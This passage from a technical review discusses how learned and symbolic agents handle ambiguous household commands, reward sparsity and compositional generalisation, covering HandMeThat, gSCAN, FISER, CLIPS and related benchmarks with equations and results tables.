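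DRRN, the learned agent, beat NAIL in Jericho, which gave it a list of valid actions that NAIL had to work out for itself. DRRN also trained on each game it was tested on, while NAIL played each game once without training. DRRN had a list of valid actions in HandMeThat too, but failed there, so the list alone can't explain the difference in its results.

The frequency of rewards is a more promising explanation. These are the scores for six of the games:

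| Game | Average steps between rewards | DRRN | NAIL | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detective* | 2 | 197.8 | 136.9 | 360 |
| *Library* | 5 | 17 | 0.9 | 30 |
| *Deephome* | 6 | 1 | 13.3 | 300 |
| *Zork I* | 9 | 32.6 | 10.3 | 350 |
| *9:05* | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Zork III* | 39 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 7 |

DRRN beat NAIL in seven of the eight games that gave a reward at least every six steps on average; the exception was *Deephome*. In the five games that averaged 20 or more steps between rewards, DRRN scored higher in only one, by 0.1 points. The game most like HandMeThat is *9:05*, which gives a single reward at the end, and neither agent scored in it.

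The number of choices also matters. In *Zork I*, the player can earn the first 10 points with four actions: go south, go east, open a window and climb in. Fetching the dusty document also takes four actions. But judging by the valid actions in a transcript that Hausknecht and colleagues print, the *Zork I* player has only three to five choices at each step. A random player would take this route about once in 240 tries, compared with once in 160,000 for the document.

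The house in *Zork I* is in the same place in every game, so DRRN can return to the window once it has found it, and a memorised route is enough to earn the first points. In the transcript, the score of the chosen action climbs from about 16 at the start to about 29 for the step through the window. HandMeThat tests the agent in rooms it has never seen, where the sofa may hold a sock instead of a document, so the agent must learn how the right object depends on the person's words and actions.

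### Moving blocks with shaped rewards

Reinforcement learning can also work when every command is different. In *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017) trained an agent to follow commands such as "Place Toyota block just to the right of The SRI Block". The agent saw the board as an image. At each step it could move one of 20 blocks in one of four directions or stop, which gave it 81 possible actions. An average task took about 15 steps, so an agent that got a positive reward only for finishing would almost never get one.

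Misra and colleagues therefore added two shaping terms. The first is

$$F(s,s') = \phi(s') - \phi(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ is minus the distance between the present arrangement of blocks and the correct one, in block widths. Moving a block closer earns points and moving it away loses them, so pushing it back and forth gains nothing. The second term encourages the agent to copy the demonstrated action whenever the board looks much like one in the demonstration. HandMeThat's bonuses required every earlier action to be right, but an agent that strays here can still earn rewards by getting back on course.

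They also trained the agent to maximise only the immediate reward of each action, an approach called a contextual bandit. This works because the shaping terms judge every move at once, and the agent doesn't have to pass values back from a distant success. The test results show the average distance from the correct arrangement:

| Method | Error, in block widths |
|---|---|
| Shaped immediate reward | 3.78 |
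| Supervised learning from demonstrations | 4.95 |
| REINFORCE, which maximises the total reward, with the same shaping | 5.69 |
| Deep Q-learning, with the same shaping | 6.15 |
| Stopping at once | 6.23 |

The successful method's error was 24% lower than supervised learning's. Deep Q-learning, which belongs to the same family as DRRN, did barely better than leaving the blocks alone, even with both shaping terms. Misra and colleagues attribute this to limited data, since methods that maximise long-term reward need many more examples. They had about 11,900 training commands, not far from the 8,000 training episodes in HandMeThat's first edition. Given this result, DRRN's failure with bonuses seems less surprising.

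The block-moving agent was still far from reliable. It finished nearly four block widths from the target on average, and in development tests it used all 40 moves 55% of the time, often because it came close to the target but failed to stop. Measuring distance reflects partial progress, whereas an agent on HandMeThat fails if it picks up the right document but never delivers it.

A similar shaping term might suit HandMeThat. The benchmark already has a planner that could count the actions the robot still needs, and $\phi(s)$ could be minus that count. The robot would then earn a point for each useful action, whichever route it took, and lose the point if it put the document back. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum don't report testing this.

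### Newer agents that start with some skill

Recent language-model agents can learn even from a single reward at the end of a task, partly because they sometimes succeed before training. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ALFWorld's unambiguous household commands. Its smaller model succeeded 4.1% of the time before training and 72.8% after training with a standard method that compares attempts within a group, using only the final reward. If all tasks were equally hard, a group of eight attempts at the initial success rate would contain at least one success about 28% of the time. At HandMeThat's odds of 1 in 4,300, only about one group in 540 would contain a success.

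Du and colleagues raised this to 90.1% by changing where practice begins. Training starts near the end of a successful demonstration, where the agent needs only a few correct actions, and the starting point moves back as the agent becomes reliable. Later, the agent practises from the true beginning and from situations its own choices lead to. A larger model improved from 14.8% to 96.1%. On HandMeThat, this method would begin with the robot standing beside the person, already holding the document. The agent would first learn to deliver objects and only later to choose them, which is the step that depends on understanding the request.

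Guidance from a model that already has some skill can also help an agent explore. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning often failed on simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards. Occasional guidance from a pretrained robot model raised success rates, and the robots often kept improving after the guidance stopped.

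The closest recent parallel to HandMeThat comes from Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*. Their simulated robot hears requests such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in homes with several cups, and it can ask questions to find out which one the person wants. They started from a pretrained model that handles both images and text, and trained it with three kinds of reward:

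| Reward | Success in new homes | Success with harder ambiguities |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Steps such as finding and picking up the right cup | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| Steps and useful questions | 89.8% | 65.2% |

Even a pretrained model learned nothing useful from the first reward. The second reward, which is similar to HandMeThat's bonuses, worked much better than they did, perhaps because of the model's pretraining or its 50 million steps of practice. It still did not directly reward the robot for finding out which cup the person meant. For the third reward, a language model that was told which cup was right judged whether each question helped to identify it. The robot did not have this information in tests, but it needed the feedback in training to learn which questions to ask.

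## Failures on commands that are not ambiguous

Clarifying questions help only when a command is ambiguous, but learned agents also fail on unambiguous commands. The clearest evidence comes from gSCAN, a test that Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. Every gSCAN command has one correct interpretation, and a program with the rules built in can follow all of them.

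### A small world with exact commands

The agent moves around a six-by-six grid that contains circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. A small grammar builds each command from a verb ("walk to", "push" or "pull"), an object description and sometimes an adverb, as in "pull a yellow small cylinder hesitantly". The agent outputs a list of actions: walk, push, pull, stay, turn left or turn right.

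Another part of the program builds a grid to suit the command. It chooses a target, places the agent some distance away and adds other objects, but only the target fits the description. If the command contains "small", the program also adds a larger object of the same kind, so the agent can't ignore the word. The adverbs have exact meanings too. Moving "cautiously" means looking left and right before each step, and moving "while spinning" means making four left turns first. Objects of size 3 or 4 are heavy and need two pushes to move one square. In HandMeThat's terms, every command would be at level 1.

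The code that generates the examples also works out the correct actions, so it is itself a hand-written solution. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) built another in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*. The language model GPT-3 translated each command into a few logical facts, and hand-written rules worked out the actions. This system was correct on all 1,000 examples they tried from each of eight test sets. With a smaller version of GPT-3, it made 17 mistakes, all in the translation.

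The rules had less of an advantage here than HandMeThat's heuristic agent did, because the networks in gSCAN also receive the grid as exact symbols and don't have to find the objects in a long text. But the people who wrote the rules knew what every word meant, while the networks had to learn this from examples.

### Leaving combinations out of the training data

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Ruis and colleagues tested it on particular combinations that they had removed from the training data, which still had 367,933 examples. Their baseline is a sequence-to-sequence network trained by behaviour cloning, like HandMeThat's Seq2Seq agent. The baseline succeeds on a command only if its whole list of actions is correct.

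| Test | Missing from the training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 97.7% |
| Yellow squares | Commands that call a yellow square "yellow" | 55.0% |
| Red squares | Red squares as targets | 23.5% |
| New direction | Targets to the south-west | 0.0% |
| Relative size | Commands that call a size 2 circle "small" | 35.0% |
| Heavy squares | Pushing squares of size 3 | 92.5% |
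| New adverb | All but one example of "cautiously" | 0.0% |
| Adverb with a new verb | Pulling "while spinning" | 22.7% |
| Longer answers (separate training set) | Answers of more than 15 actions | 2.1% |

The ordinary test uses grids the network has not seen, so the network can follow clear commands in new surroundings. It can also handle some new combinations. For example, it had learned from pulling size 3 squares that they are heavy, and it applied this correctly when pushing them.

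Red squares appeared in the background during training but were never the target. When a command's target was "the red square", the network succeeded 8.5% of the time, while an agent that walked to a random object would have succeeded 16.7% of the time. The network may have learned that red squares are never the target.

Ruis and colleagues also tried GECA, which makes new training examples by swapping phrases found in similar sentences. It raised the success rate on red squares to 78.8% but lowered it on the ordinary test to 87.6%, because many words in gSCAN are not interchangeable.

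### Walking south-west

The 0% for the new direction is the most striking failure, because the network had practised walking south and walking west, along with every other direction except the one between them. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) give an example from a later network in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*. The agent faces east, and the command is "walk to a blue square". The square is one step west and one step south, so the correct answer is:

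1. Turn left twice to face west.
2. Walk one square.
3. Turn left to face south.
4. Walk one square.

The network turned right, walked one square south and stopped. It had reached the correct row but not the correct column.

The training examples suggest why. The demonstrations always go east or west before going north or south. In a plain walking command, an agent that has gone west either stops or turns right to go north. It never turns left, because that would take it south-west. Behaviour cloning trains a network to match what usually comes next, so the network is likely to give the correct left turn almost no probability.

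The network does seem to locate the target. Ruis and colleagues found that their baseline gave the most weight to the correct square and reached the correct row or column 63% of the time, but didn't reach the square itself. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) tested this more directly in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* by adding the target's exact location to the network's input. The success rate was still 0%. The difficulty was in putting familiar movements together in a new order.

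### Finding the small circle

The network goes to the wrong object when a command depends on relative size. Suppose there are two green circles, of sizes 2 and 4, and the command is "walk to the small green circle". A person would compare the two and pick the smaller one. The network's training data included 29,966 examples with a size 2 circle as the target, under names such as "green circle" and "big circle", but never "small circle".

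A network could fit those examples without comparing sizes. With size 2 left out, every circle described as "small" in training has size 1 or size 3, since a circle of size 4 is never the smaller of two. A network that memorised those two sizes would fit the training examples perfectly but fail the test, where the small circle has size 2.

The baseline's results look more like guessing. When the command gave the circle's colour, the network succeeded 53% of the time. In such cases the grid always has two circles of that colour, so an agent that ignored "small" and picked one at random would succeed about half the time. In 96% of its errors, the network gave the most weight to something other than the correct circle. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the network had no understanding of "small", although its overall score of 35% might suggest a partial one.

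### What better networks solved

Qiu and colleagues trained a transformer, a type of network that weighs each part of its input against the others, on the same data as the baseline. It scored at least 99% on the tests of yellow squares, red squares, relative size and heavy squares. The baseline used information about the words to process the grid, while the transformer also used information about the grid to process the words.

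When Qiu and colleagues removed this two-way connection, success fell to 31% on yellow squares, 32% on red squares and 43% on relative size, but was still 97% on the ordinary test. The training data therefore contained enough information for these tests, and the baseline failed them because of its design.

The better design still needed a lot of data. Its success rates dropped sharply on most tests when Qiu and colleagues trained it on less than about 40% of the examples (roughly 147,000), even though the language has only 18 words. HandMeThat has far more words and objects, and its first edition had only a small fraction as many training episodes.

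Three of the tests have been much more stubborn:

| Method | New direction | New adverb | Pulling while spinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (Ruis and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Transformer (Qiu and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Transformer told the target's location (Sikarwar and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| GPT-3 with hand-written rules (Yang and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

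*Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) describes an agent that does much better on pulling while spinning by making its own worked examples. Given a command, one network writes similar commands for the same grid, such as pushing the object while spinning or pulling it hesitantly. Another network solves them, and a third uses the solutions as examples when it attempts the original command. This raised the success rate on pulling while spinning from 22% to 80%. The paper lists only one learned agent that did better, a specialised 2022 design by Hein and Diepold that needed extra information in training about which object was the target. When the researchers had a language model reword the commands in more natural English, the agent still succeeded 59% of the time.

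The same method reached only 3% on the new direction and 0% on the new adverb. Even with examples chosen using prior knowledge of what would help, it reached only 50% and 0%. Spilsbury and colleagues think the required patterns of action are too rare in training, even counting patterns with the same shape but different actions. They also list 43.6% on the new direction for a 2022 method by Setzler, Howland and Phillips, so a learned agent can succeed on some of that test.

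Training on more adverbs doesn't necessarily help either. *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (2022), by Ruis and Lake, added 150 adverbs to the original four, and an ordinary network still failed to generalise. A network with separate parts for tasks such as perception and navigation could use the extra adverbs, but its success rate on the new direction was still 0%, according to the comparison by Spilsbury and colleagues.

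### When the examples fit more than one rule

The new adverb test isn't an entirely fair comparison with hand-written rules, because the people who wrote the rules could look up what "cautiously" means, while the network had to work it out from one demonstration. But the baseline still succeeded only 4.6% of the time after 50 demonstrations, so a lack of demonstrations is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

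Sikarwar and colleagues found a clearer case of unfairness in ReaSCAN, a later test with longer commands. A command might ask for a red square that is in a row with a blue cylinder that is in a column with a green circle. Here the cylinder is in the column with the circle. If "and" replaced the second "that is", the square would be in that column instead. People know the difference, but nothing in the training examples distinguishes the two forms. A network that treats them as the same fits every training example but fails the test. Their network succeeded on 27.3% of these commands.

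So a command can be clear to a person even when the training examples fit more than one meaning. In HandMeThat, by contrast, even a fluent listener may need to know what the speaker is doing to understand the command. The south-west commands have neither problem, since the training examples show what the words mean and the network can even locate the target.

### Does built-in structure still help?

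BabyAI, another grid world with exact commands, has a hand-written bot that solves its levels. Ruis and colleagues note that learned agents in BabyAI need large numbers of demonstrations and generalise poorly. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of training. In *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 162 tasks based on BabyAI, such as "pick up a red object that is not a ball".

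Their agent, CERLLA, first practises for 19 million steps to learn the value of actions for six colours and three shapes. It then combines these values with fixed logical operations. For "pick up the red key", it uses

$$Q_{\text{red and key}}(s,g,a) = \min\{Q_{\text{red}}(s,g,a),\, Q_{\text{key}}(s,g,a)\},$$

where $Q(s,g,a)$ estimates the total reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ on the way to object $g$. The minimum is high only if the object is both red and a key. A language model learns which combination each command calls for by proposing several and keeping those that work.

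CERLLA reached a 92% success rate, the same as an agent given the correct combinations. A network modelled on BabyAI's original learner reached 80% in the same total number of steps, counting CERLLA's early practice. CERLLA's structure helped, but it also suited the tasks perfectly, because the researchers had built every task from colours, shapes and the same logical operations.

More recently, *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for household tasks that combines neural networks with explicit rules about what each action requires and changes. The agent looks around and records where the relevant objects are. A language model then writes a plan, while the system blocks any word that would lead to an impossible action and a search program compares the possible plans.

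With a model of 4 billion parameters, this agent completed 90.3% of the tasks in ALFWorld. A model of 27 billion parameters from the same family, choosing each action directly from what it saw, completed 26.9%. Tests with the larger model show what the parts contributed to planning:

| Planning method | Success rate in ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 15.4% |
| With impossible actions blocked | 32.3% |
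| With search | 29.2% |
| With both | 95.5% |

The agent's gain came from planning, not from understanding commands better, because it received each goal as a formula taken from the benchmark, much as HandMeThat's heuristic agent received its requests. Language models can also do well without a symbolic planner. Those that Du and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning scored about as high on ALFWorld, whereas the direct models here had no special training for the task.

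Explicit rules can also handle new combinations of words if someone supplies the rules. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a network that trains on randomly generated grammars and then receives the grammar of SCAN, the gridless predecessor of gSCAN. The network follows 99.6% of SCAN's commands. Transformers trained directly on SCAN do well on ordinary commands but fail on longer ones and on new sentence patterns.

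A low score on an ambiguous test is therefore hard to interpret. A vague request in a HandMeThat room also gives the network a new combination of words, objects and places, and the network may fail for that reason alone, as its poor results at level 1 suggest. To check, researchers could keep the room and the correct object the same but have the person describe the object in full. If the agent still brought the wrong thing, ambiguity could not be the whole explanation.

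## Agents that infer the person's intention before acting

When an agent names the object it thinks the person wants before it moves, a tester can tell whether it misunderstood the request or failed to deliver the object. Wan, Wu and colleagues built an agent like this for HandMeThat, using an approach they called FISER, for "Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning". By social reasoning they mean working out what the person wants, and by embodied reasoning they mean working out how to fetch it. FISER beat the hand-written rule on ambiguous requests, but not on clear ones.

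### How FISER works

FISER is a transformer with about 5 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models. Wan, Wu and colleagues trained it from scratch on HandMeThat's second edition. It receives a description of the room, the person's earlier actions, her request, and a record of the robot's actions so far.

FISER receives one token for each object, whereas the Seq2Seq agent received running text. Each token is a list of numbers that combines the object's type, attributes (such as whether it is open) and location. The person and the robot are also represented as objects. The record of the person's actions uses the same tokens, so when she picks up document 0, the record already includes the fact that it is a document. The network only has to compare tokens to detect that the sofa holds more of what she has been handling.

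The network has nine layers. After the sixth, it predicts which object in the room the person wants. This prediction replaces the person's request as input to the last three layers, which choose the robot's actions. If the person says "Please give me the dusty one", the last three layers should receive "document 2" and have no ambiguity to resolve.

After the third layer, the network can optionally predict the person's subgoal in four parts, such as "all, book, inside, box". This prediction then replaces the record of her actions.

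To choose an action, the network scores its type $a$ and up to two objects or places, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$\log P(a,x_1,x_2) \approx \log P(a) + \log P(x_1 \mid a) + \log P(x_2 \mid a).$$

The agent also has a list of the actions possible at that moment, and it takes the listed action with the highest score. This can prevent a mistake. When the robot is at the sofa, for example, the network may score a sock in the bathtub slightly higher than document 2, but picking up the sock isn't on the list, so the robot picks up the document.

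Wan, Wu and colleagues trained the agent in two ways. In joint training, a single network learns to predict both the object and the actions. In separate training, one network learns to interpret requests, and another learns to plan when given the correct object. In tests, the planner receives the interpreter's prediction instead. They also trained a plain transformer, which has the same inputs but learns only from the expert's actions.

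| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 77.7% | 55.3% | 36.3% | 38.3% |
| Predicts the object, joint training | 74.3% | 73.7% | 47.3% | 41.3% |
| Predicts the object, separate training | 89.0% | 74.0% | 52.3% | 42.7% |
| Predicts the subgoal and object, joint training | 61.0% | 66.7% | 47.0% | 42.0% |
| Predicts the subgoal and object, separate training | 72.0% | 74.0% | 52.3% | 51.0% |

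### Where the improvement came from

The hand-written rule succeeded in 100%, 64.0%, 39.2% and 29.2% of episodes at levels 1 to 4. The separately trained agent that predicts only the object was 10 to 14 percentage points ahead at levels 2 to 4, but 11 points behind at level 1. Each level apparently had only 100 test episodes, so the lead at level 2 could by itself be due to chance, but similar leads at all three levels are very unlikely to be.

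The plain transformer had already closed about two thirds of the gap between the Seq2Seq agent and the rule at level 1, three quarters at level 2 and nearly nine tenths at level 3, and it outperformed the rule at level 4. Like the Seq2Seq agent, it learned by copying an expert on the second edition's training set, and its training included no information about what the person wanted. Most of the gap must therefore have come from the design of the Seq2Seq network and the form of its input.

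The network, the object tokens and the list of possible actions all changed together, and Wan, Wu and colleagues did not test them separately, so it is harder to say which mattered most. The list can't be enough by itself, because DRRN also had one and almost never succeeded.

Even with the better design, the plain transformer was 9 points behind the rule at level 2 and 3 points behind at level 3. Training it to predict the wanted object put it ahead of the rule. In joint training, this raised the success rate by 18 points at level 2 and 11 at level 3, but did not raise it at level 1. Object labels probably help because they directly teach the network which object to choose, whereas demonstrations mostly teach the delivery routine.

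Separate training mostly helped with clear requests, raising the success rate from 74.3% to 89.0% at level 1 but barely changing it at level 2. Wan, Wu and colleagues suggest that planning and interpretation need different internal representations, so training them together harms interpretation. Separate training seems to have helped planning too, because the success rate at level 1 rose by about 15 points while the share of correct object predictions rose by only about 6, from 87.8% to 93.4%. A planner that always trains with the correct object can learn to go straight to it, whereas in joint training the predicted object is sometimes wrong, so the planner may learn not to rely on it.

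These prediction figures may make the agent look better at interpretation than it is. At level 3, the separately trained version predicted the right object 76.5% of the time but succeeded in only 52.3% of episodes. Trouble carrying objects probably doesn't explain the gap, because nearly all correct predictions at level 1 led to success, and a vague request shouldn't make an object harder to carry. Perhaps the accuracy figure counts every step of a demonstration, including those where the robot already holds the object and the answer is obvious. Wan, Wu and colleagues do not say how they calculated the figure.

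With separate training, predicting the subgoal first raised the success rate at level 4 from 42.7% to 51.0% but lowered it at level 1 from 89.0% to 72.0%. With 100 episodes, the gain at level 4 could be chance. Wan, Wu and colleagues attribute the drop at level 1 to the extra prediction using up capacity that simple requests need for planning. Prediction errors probably contributed too. The predicted subgoal was wrong in about a quarter of level 1 cases, and because it replaces the record of the person's actions, the later layers can't use that record to correct it.

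The gain at level 4 is plausible because an agent can learn what the simulated person usually asks for. People succeeded in only 30% of level 4 episodes, but they hadn't trained on 100,000 of her requests as the agent had.

Wan, Wu and colleagues also looked at failures in 100 level 2 episodes. FISER largely avoided planning errors and rarely brought the person something she had already put away, a mistake the hand-written rule may often make. FISER's main remaining problem was choosing the wrong object.

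### What FISER was given

FISER also had some privileged information. Its object tokens were far easier to use than the Seq2Seq agent's text, and it had a list of possible actions, so it did not have to learn which commands the environment would accept. Unlike the hand-written rule, FISER read the request in English and had to learn how to fetch things.

The agent also had labels for the wanted object and the subgoal, but only in training. These labels take no extra work to produce in HandMeThat, because the program that generates each request has access to the person's intended meaning. In a real home, someone would have to record what people meant by thousands of vague requests. The rule required only one observation about how people behave, plus a planner and some code to apply it.

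All of FISER's tests also used goals from the same 25 templates as its training. A new room might have different objects in different places, but the agent had already seen every kind of task the person was doing.

### Working backwards from actions and words

FISER learns the connection between evidence and intention from labelled examples. Inverse planning computes it instead, using a model of how people pursue their goals. An ordinary planner starts with a goal and works out the actions. Inverse planning takes a list of possible goals and calculates how well each one explains what the person did and said. For a goal $g$, actions $a$ and words $u$, Bayes' rule gives

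$$P(g \mid a,u) \propto P(g)\,P(a \mid g)\,P(u \mid g),$$

if the words depend only on the goal and not on the earlier actions. The prior $P(g)$ is the probability of the goal before the robot has seen or heard anything.

Suppose a person is making a salad, a stew or a snack plate, and all three are equally likely at first. She takes an onion out of the fridge, which fits a salad or a stew much better than a snack plate. She then asks, "Can you pass me the orange one?" The fridge still holds a cucumber for the salad, a carrot for the stew and an orange cheese for the snack plate.

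| Goal | Probability of taking the onion | Probability of these words | Product | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 4% |
| Stew | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 87% |
| Snack plate | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 9% |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 0.230. Based on her actions alone, the salad and the stew are equally likely, at 48% each, and based on her words alone, the stew and the snack plate are equally likely, at 49% each. When the robot combines the two, the carrot is probably the right choice.

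The probabilities of actions usually come from a planner. If $C_g(a)$ is the total cost of reaching goal $g$ when she starts with action $a$, a common assumption is

$$P(a \mid g) \propto \exp[-\beta\, C_g(a)].$$

She probably takes an efficient route, and a larger $\beta$ makes this more likely. If $\beta = 1$ and the stew takes 10 steps when she goes to the fridge first but 12 when she goes to the cabinet first, she is $e^2$, or about 7, times as likely to go to the fridge first.

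With enough data, a network like FISER should learn probabilities similar to those from inverse planning, because cross-entropy training pushes its predictions towards the true distribution of answers. The network needs labelled examples, while inverse planning needs a list of goals and a planner.

### CLIPS

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) introduces CLIPS, an inverse-planning assistant. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both herself and the robot, and that her request describes some of the robot's actions in that plan.

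A planner works out such a joint plan for each possible goal. CLIPS takes the next few actions in the plan and keeps the ones worth mentioning, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door. It uses these to build a set of short commands that the person might have had in mind. A language model then estimates how likely she would be to express each command in the words she used. The language model doesn't have to infer her goal, so a fairly small one is enough. In one of the two test settings, CLIPS used a model with 6.7 billion parameters and gave it 18 examples of commands paired with sentences.

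CLIPS doesn't treat the robot's behaviour as evidence about the person's goal. Otherwise, a robot that had stood still while she worked might infer that her plan didn't need a robot, and so favour goals she could reach alone.

The robot doesn't have to settle on one goal before it acts. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g P(g \mid \text{evidence})\, C_g(a),$$

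where $a$ is now the robot's action and $C_g(a)$ the cost of reaching the person's goal after it. In one test, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two. She is probably after a blue gem, but she may want a green one. One door leads to both gems, while unlocking the other would put the green gem out of reach. CLIPS unlocks the door that leads to both. A version that picked a goal at random, in proportion to its probability, unlocked the riskier door 66% of the time.

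Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 grid-world puzzles and 25 household problems. In the puzzles, the person wants one of four gems and needs keys to reach it. The household problems have 6 to 12 possible goals each. In one of them, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the robot has to work out that she needs three of each.

In the table, precision is the share of the robot's choices that were right, and recall is the share of all possible right choices that the robot made.

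| | Gems: probability given to true goal | Gems: precision / recall | Household: probability given to true goal | Household: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% / 97% | 63% | 87% / 100% |
| Words only | 55% | 90% / 83% | 37% | 59% / 96% |
| Actions only | 31% | 43% / 40% | 25% | 61% / 84% |
| Literal reading | – | 65% / 54% | – | 64% / 70% |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 39% / 37% | – | – |
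| People | 67% | 83% / 85% | – | – |

Like CLIPS, the literal reader uses a language model to match the sentence to possible commands, but it ignores the person's goals and earlier actions. Its low scores therefore suggest that CLIPS did well because it reasoned about the person's goals. The gem figures for the literal reader are from the better of its two versions.

In the gem problems, words alone were enough for 90% precision because the planner can already rule out keys that wouldn't be useful. Watching the person's actions helped more in the household problems, raising precision from 59% to 87%. The agent can infer how many forks and knives are needed from the plates on the table, even though the sentence doesn't include a number.

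GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, is a weak comparison because it saw a single picture of each puzzle and often misread it, naming objects that weren't there or missing which doors blocked which gems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a language model might do much better with a symbolic description of the scene. The results are therefore little evidence of whether such a model could infer goals from accurate information.

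CLIPS's lead over people should also be treated with some caution, because the researchers wrote the problems and the simulated person whom the robot helped followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. They also set the action costs by hand, so that picking up a key cost the person five times as much as the robot. HandMeThat's rule had a similar advantage. Still, CLIPS's probabilities for the gems correlated at 0.93 with the average guesses of 100 human participants, so its assumptions match quite well how people interpret these puzzles.

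### Learned rules about goals

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration Through Logic-Guided Reasoning*, infer goals with logical rules instead of a planner. In one of their examples, a person who walks slowly to the bedroom, switches on the television and sits on the sofa wants to watch television. A network proposes rules like this from records of people's actions, and the rules that support a goal add to its probability:

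$$P(g \mid a,s,\tau) \propto \exp\Big[\sum_f \alpha_f\, \xi_f(g \mid a,s,\tau)\Big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the room, $a$ is the latest action and $\tau$ is the record of earlier actions. The score $\xi_f$ measures how well rule $f$ supports the goal, and $\alpha_f$ is the rule's weight. The agent takes the most probable goal and uses reinforcement learning to choose actions that help with it. The formula has no term for the person's words, and Cao and colleagues do not explain how the agent uses a request on HandMeThat.

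They tested it on the first edition and reported these success rates for the setting in which the robot sees only its current location:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq agent | 25.5% | 10.4% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Logic-guided agent | 27.7% | 24.8% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Inferring the goal barely changed the success rate on clear requests, but it more than doubled the rate at level 2 and multiplied it by four or five at levels 3 and 4. If the figures are right, the agent overcame most of the difficulty caused by ambiguity but still failed on 72% of clear requests.

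The figures at the higher levels look too good, however. If the failures at level 1 come from trouble finding and fetching objects, and this trouble is equally common at every level, then the agent interpreted about 76% of level 3 requests and 78% of level 4 requests correctly. People who could read a description of the whole room succeeded in only 36% and 16% of such episodes.

Wan, Wu and colleagues suggest a possible explanation. Cao and colleagues used only a small set of the 69 goal templates, and a vague request is easier to interpret when there are fewer goals to choose from. The average scores are also slightly inconsistent with the other results. With a success rate of 21.7% and about four actions per success, the agent's average score at level 4 can't be lower than about −10.6, but Cao and colleagues report −11.9.

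### Whether the comparison with FISER is fair

Wan, Wu and colleagues compare the logic-guided agent's success rates directly with FISER's on first-edition episodes with familiar goals. They acknowledge that the two agents had different inputs but argue that the comparison is fair, because each had some help:

- Cao and colleagues built the possible goals into their agent by hand, while FISER learned from simplified goal labels.
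- The logic-guided agent used hand-written rules to extract information from the text, while FISER received symbolic descriptions.
- The logic-guided agent had access to every object in the room, at least in training, despite the label "partially observable".
- FISER had to handle 25 goal templates, more than the logic-guided agent did.

The original paper gives some support to the point about access to the room, since Cao and colleagues say the robot has a complete observation of its environment. But the argument leaves out some of FISER's advantages. FISER's training set was 13 times as large as the first edition's, and its test included only requests to bring something. Cao and colleagues had not released their code for HandMeThat, so Wan, Wu and colleagues couldn't run both agents on the same episodes.

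FISER led by 62 points at level 1, so it was probably much better at finding and fetching objects, though its extra training data may be part of the reason. At level 3 it led by only 7 points, on different episodes and with different sets of goals, which is weak evidence that it was better at inferring intentions.

### The cost of listing the goals

Inverse planning requires a list of goals the person might have. CLIPS keeps a plan for every possible goal, which is easy with 4 gems or 12 household tasks. HandMeThat's first version has far too many goals for this, as Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum acknowledged. When the list is long, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest sampling the most promising goals instead of planning for all of them.

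An agent can also shorten the list of possible goals by inferring only the part of the goal that matters now, as FISER's subgoal prediction does. For example, the 1,680 versions of "storing the groceries" are all made from 25 subgoals, one for each kind of food, such as "put all the carrots in the refrigerator". A robot that only has to fetch the next object usually needs to infer only the relevant subgoal.

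Writing the list also takes work and limits what the agent can understand. For Watch-and-Help, another household test, Cao and colleagues define the goals of five activities with 30 facts in total, such as a plate being on the dinner table. They acknowledge that the quality of the learned rules depends mainly on facts and relations that people define in advance.

CLIPS uses a language model instead of hand-written rules to interpret sentences, but its developers still had to list every goal. It therefore only partly fits the description by Hosseynzadeh and colleagues, who call hand-specified goals a shared weakness of older Bayesian methods and present CLIPS as part of a shift towards language models.

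If the list of possible goals is incomplete, the agent can assign a high probability to a wrong goal. Suppose the person with the onion is throwing out old food, but the robot's list includes only salads, stews and snack plates. The robot still gives the stew a probability of 87%, because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1. Adding "something else" to the list would help only if the designer could estimate how people with unknown goals act and speak.

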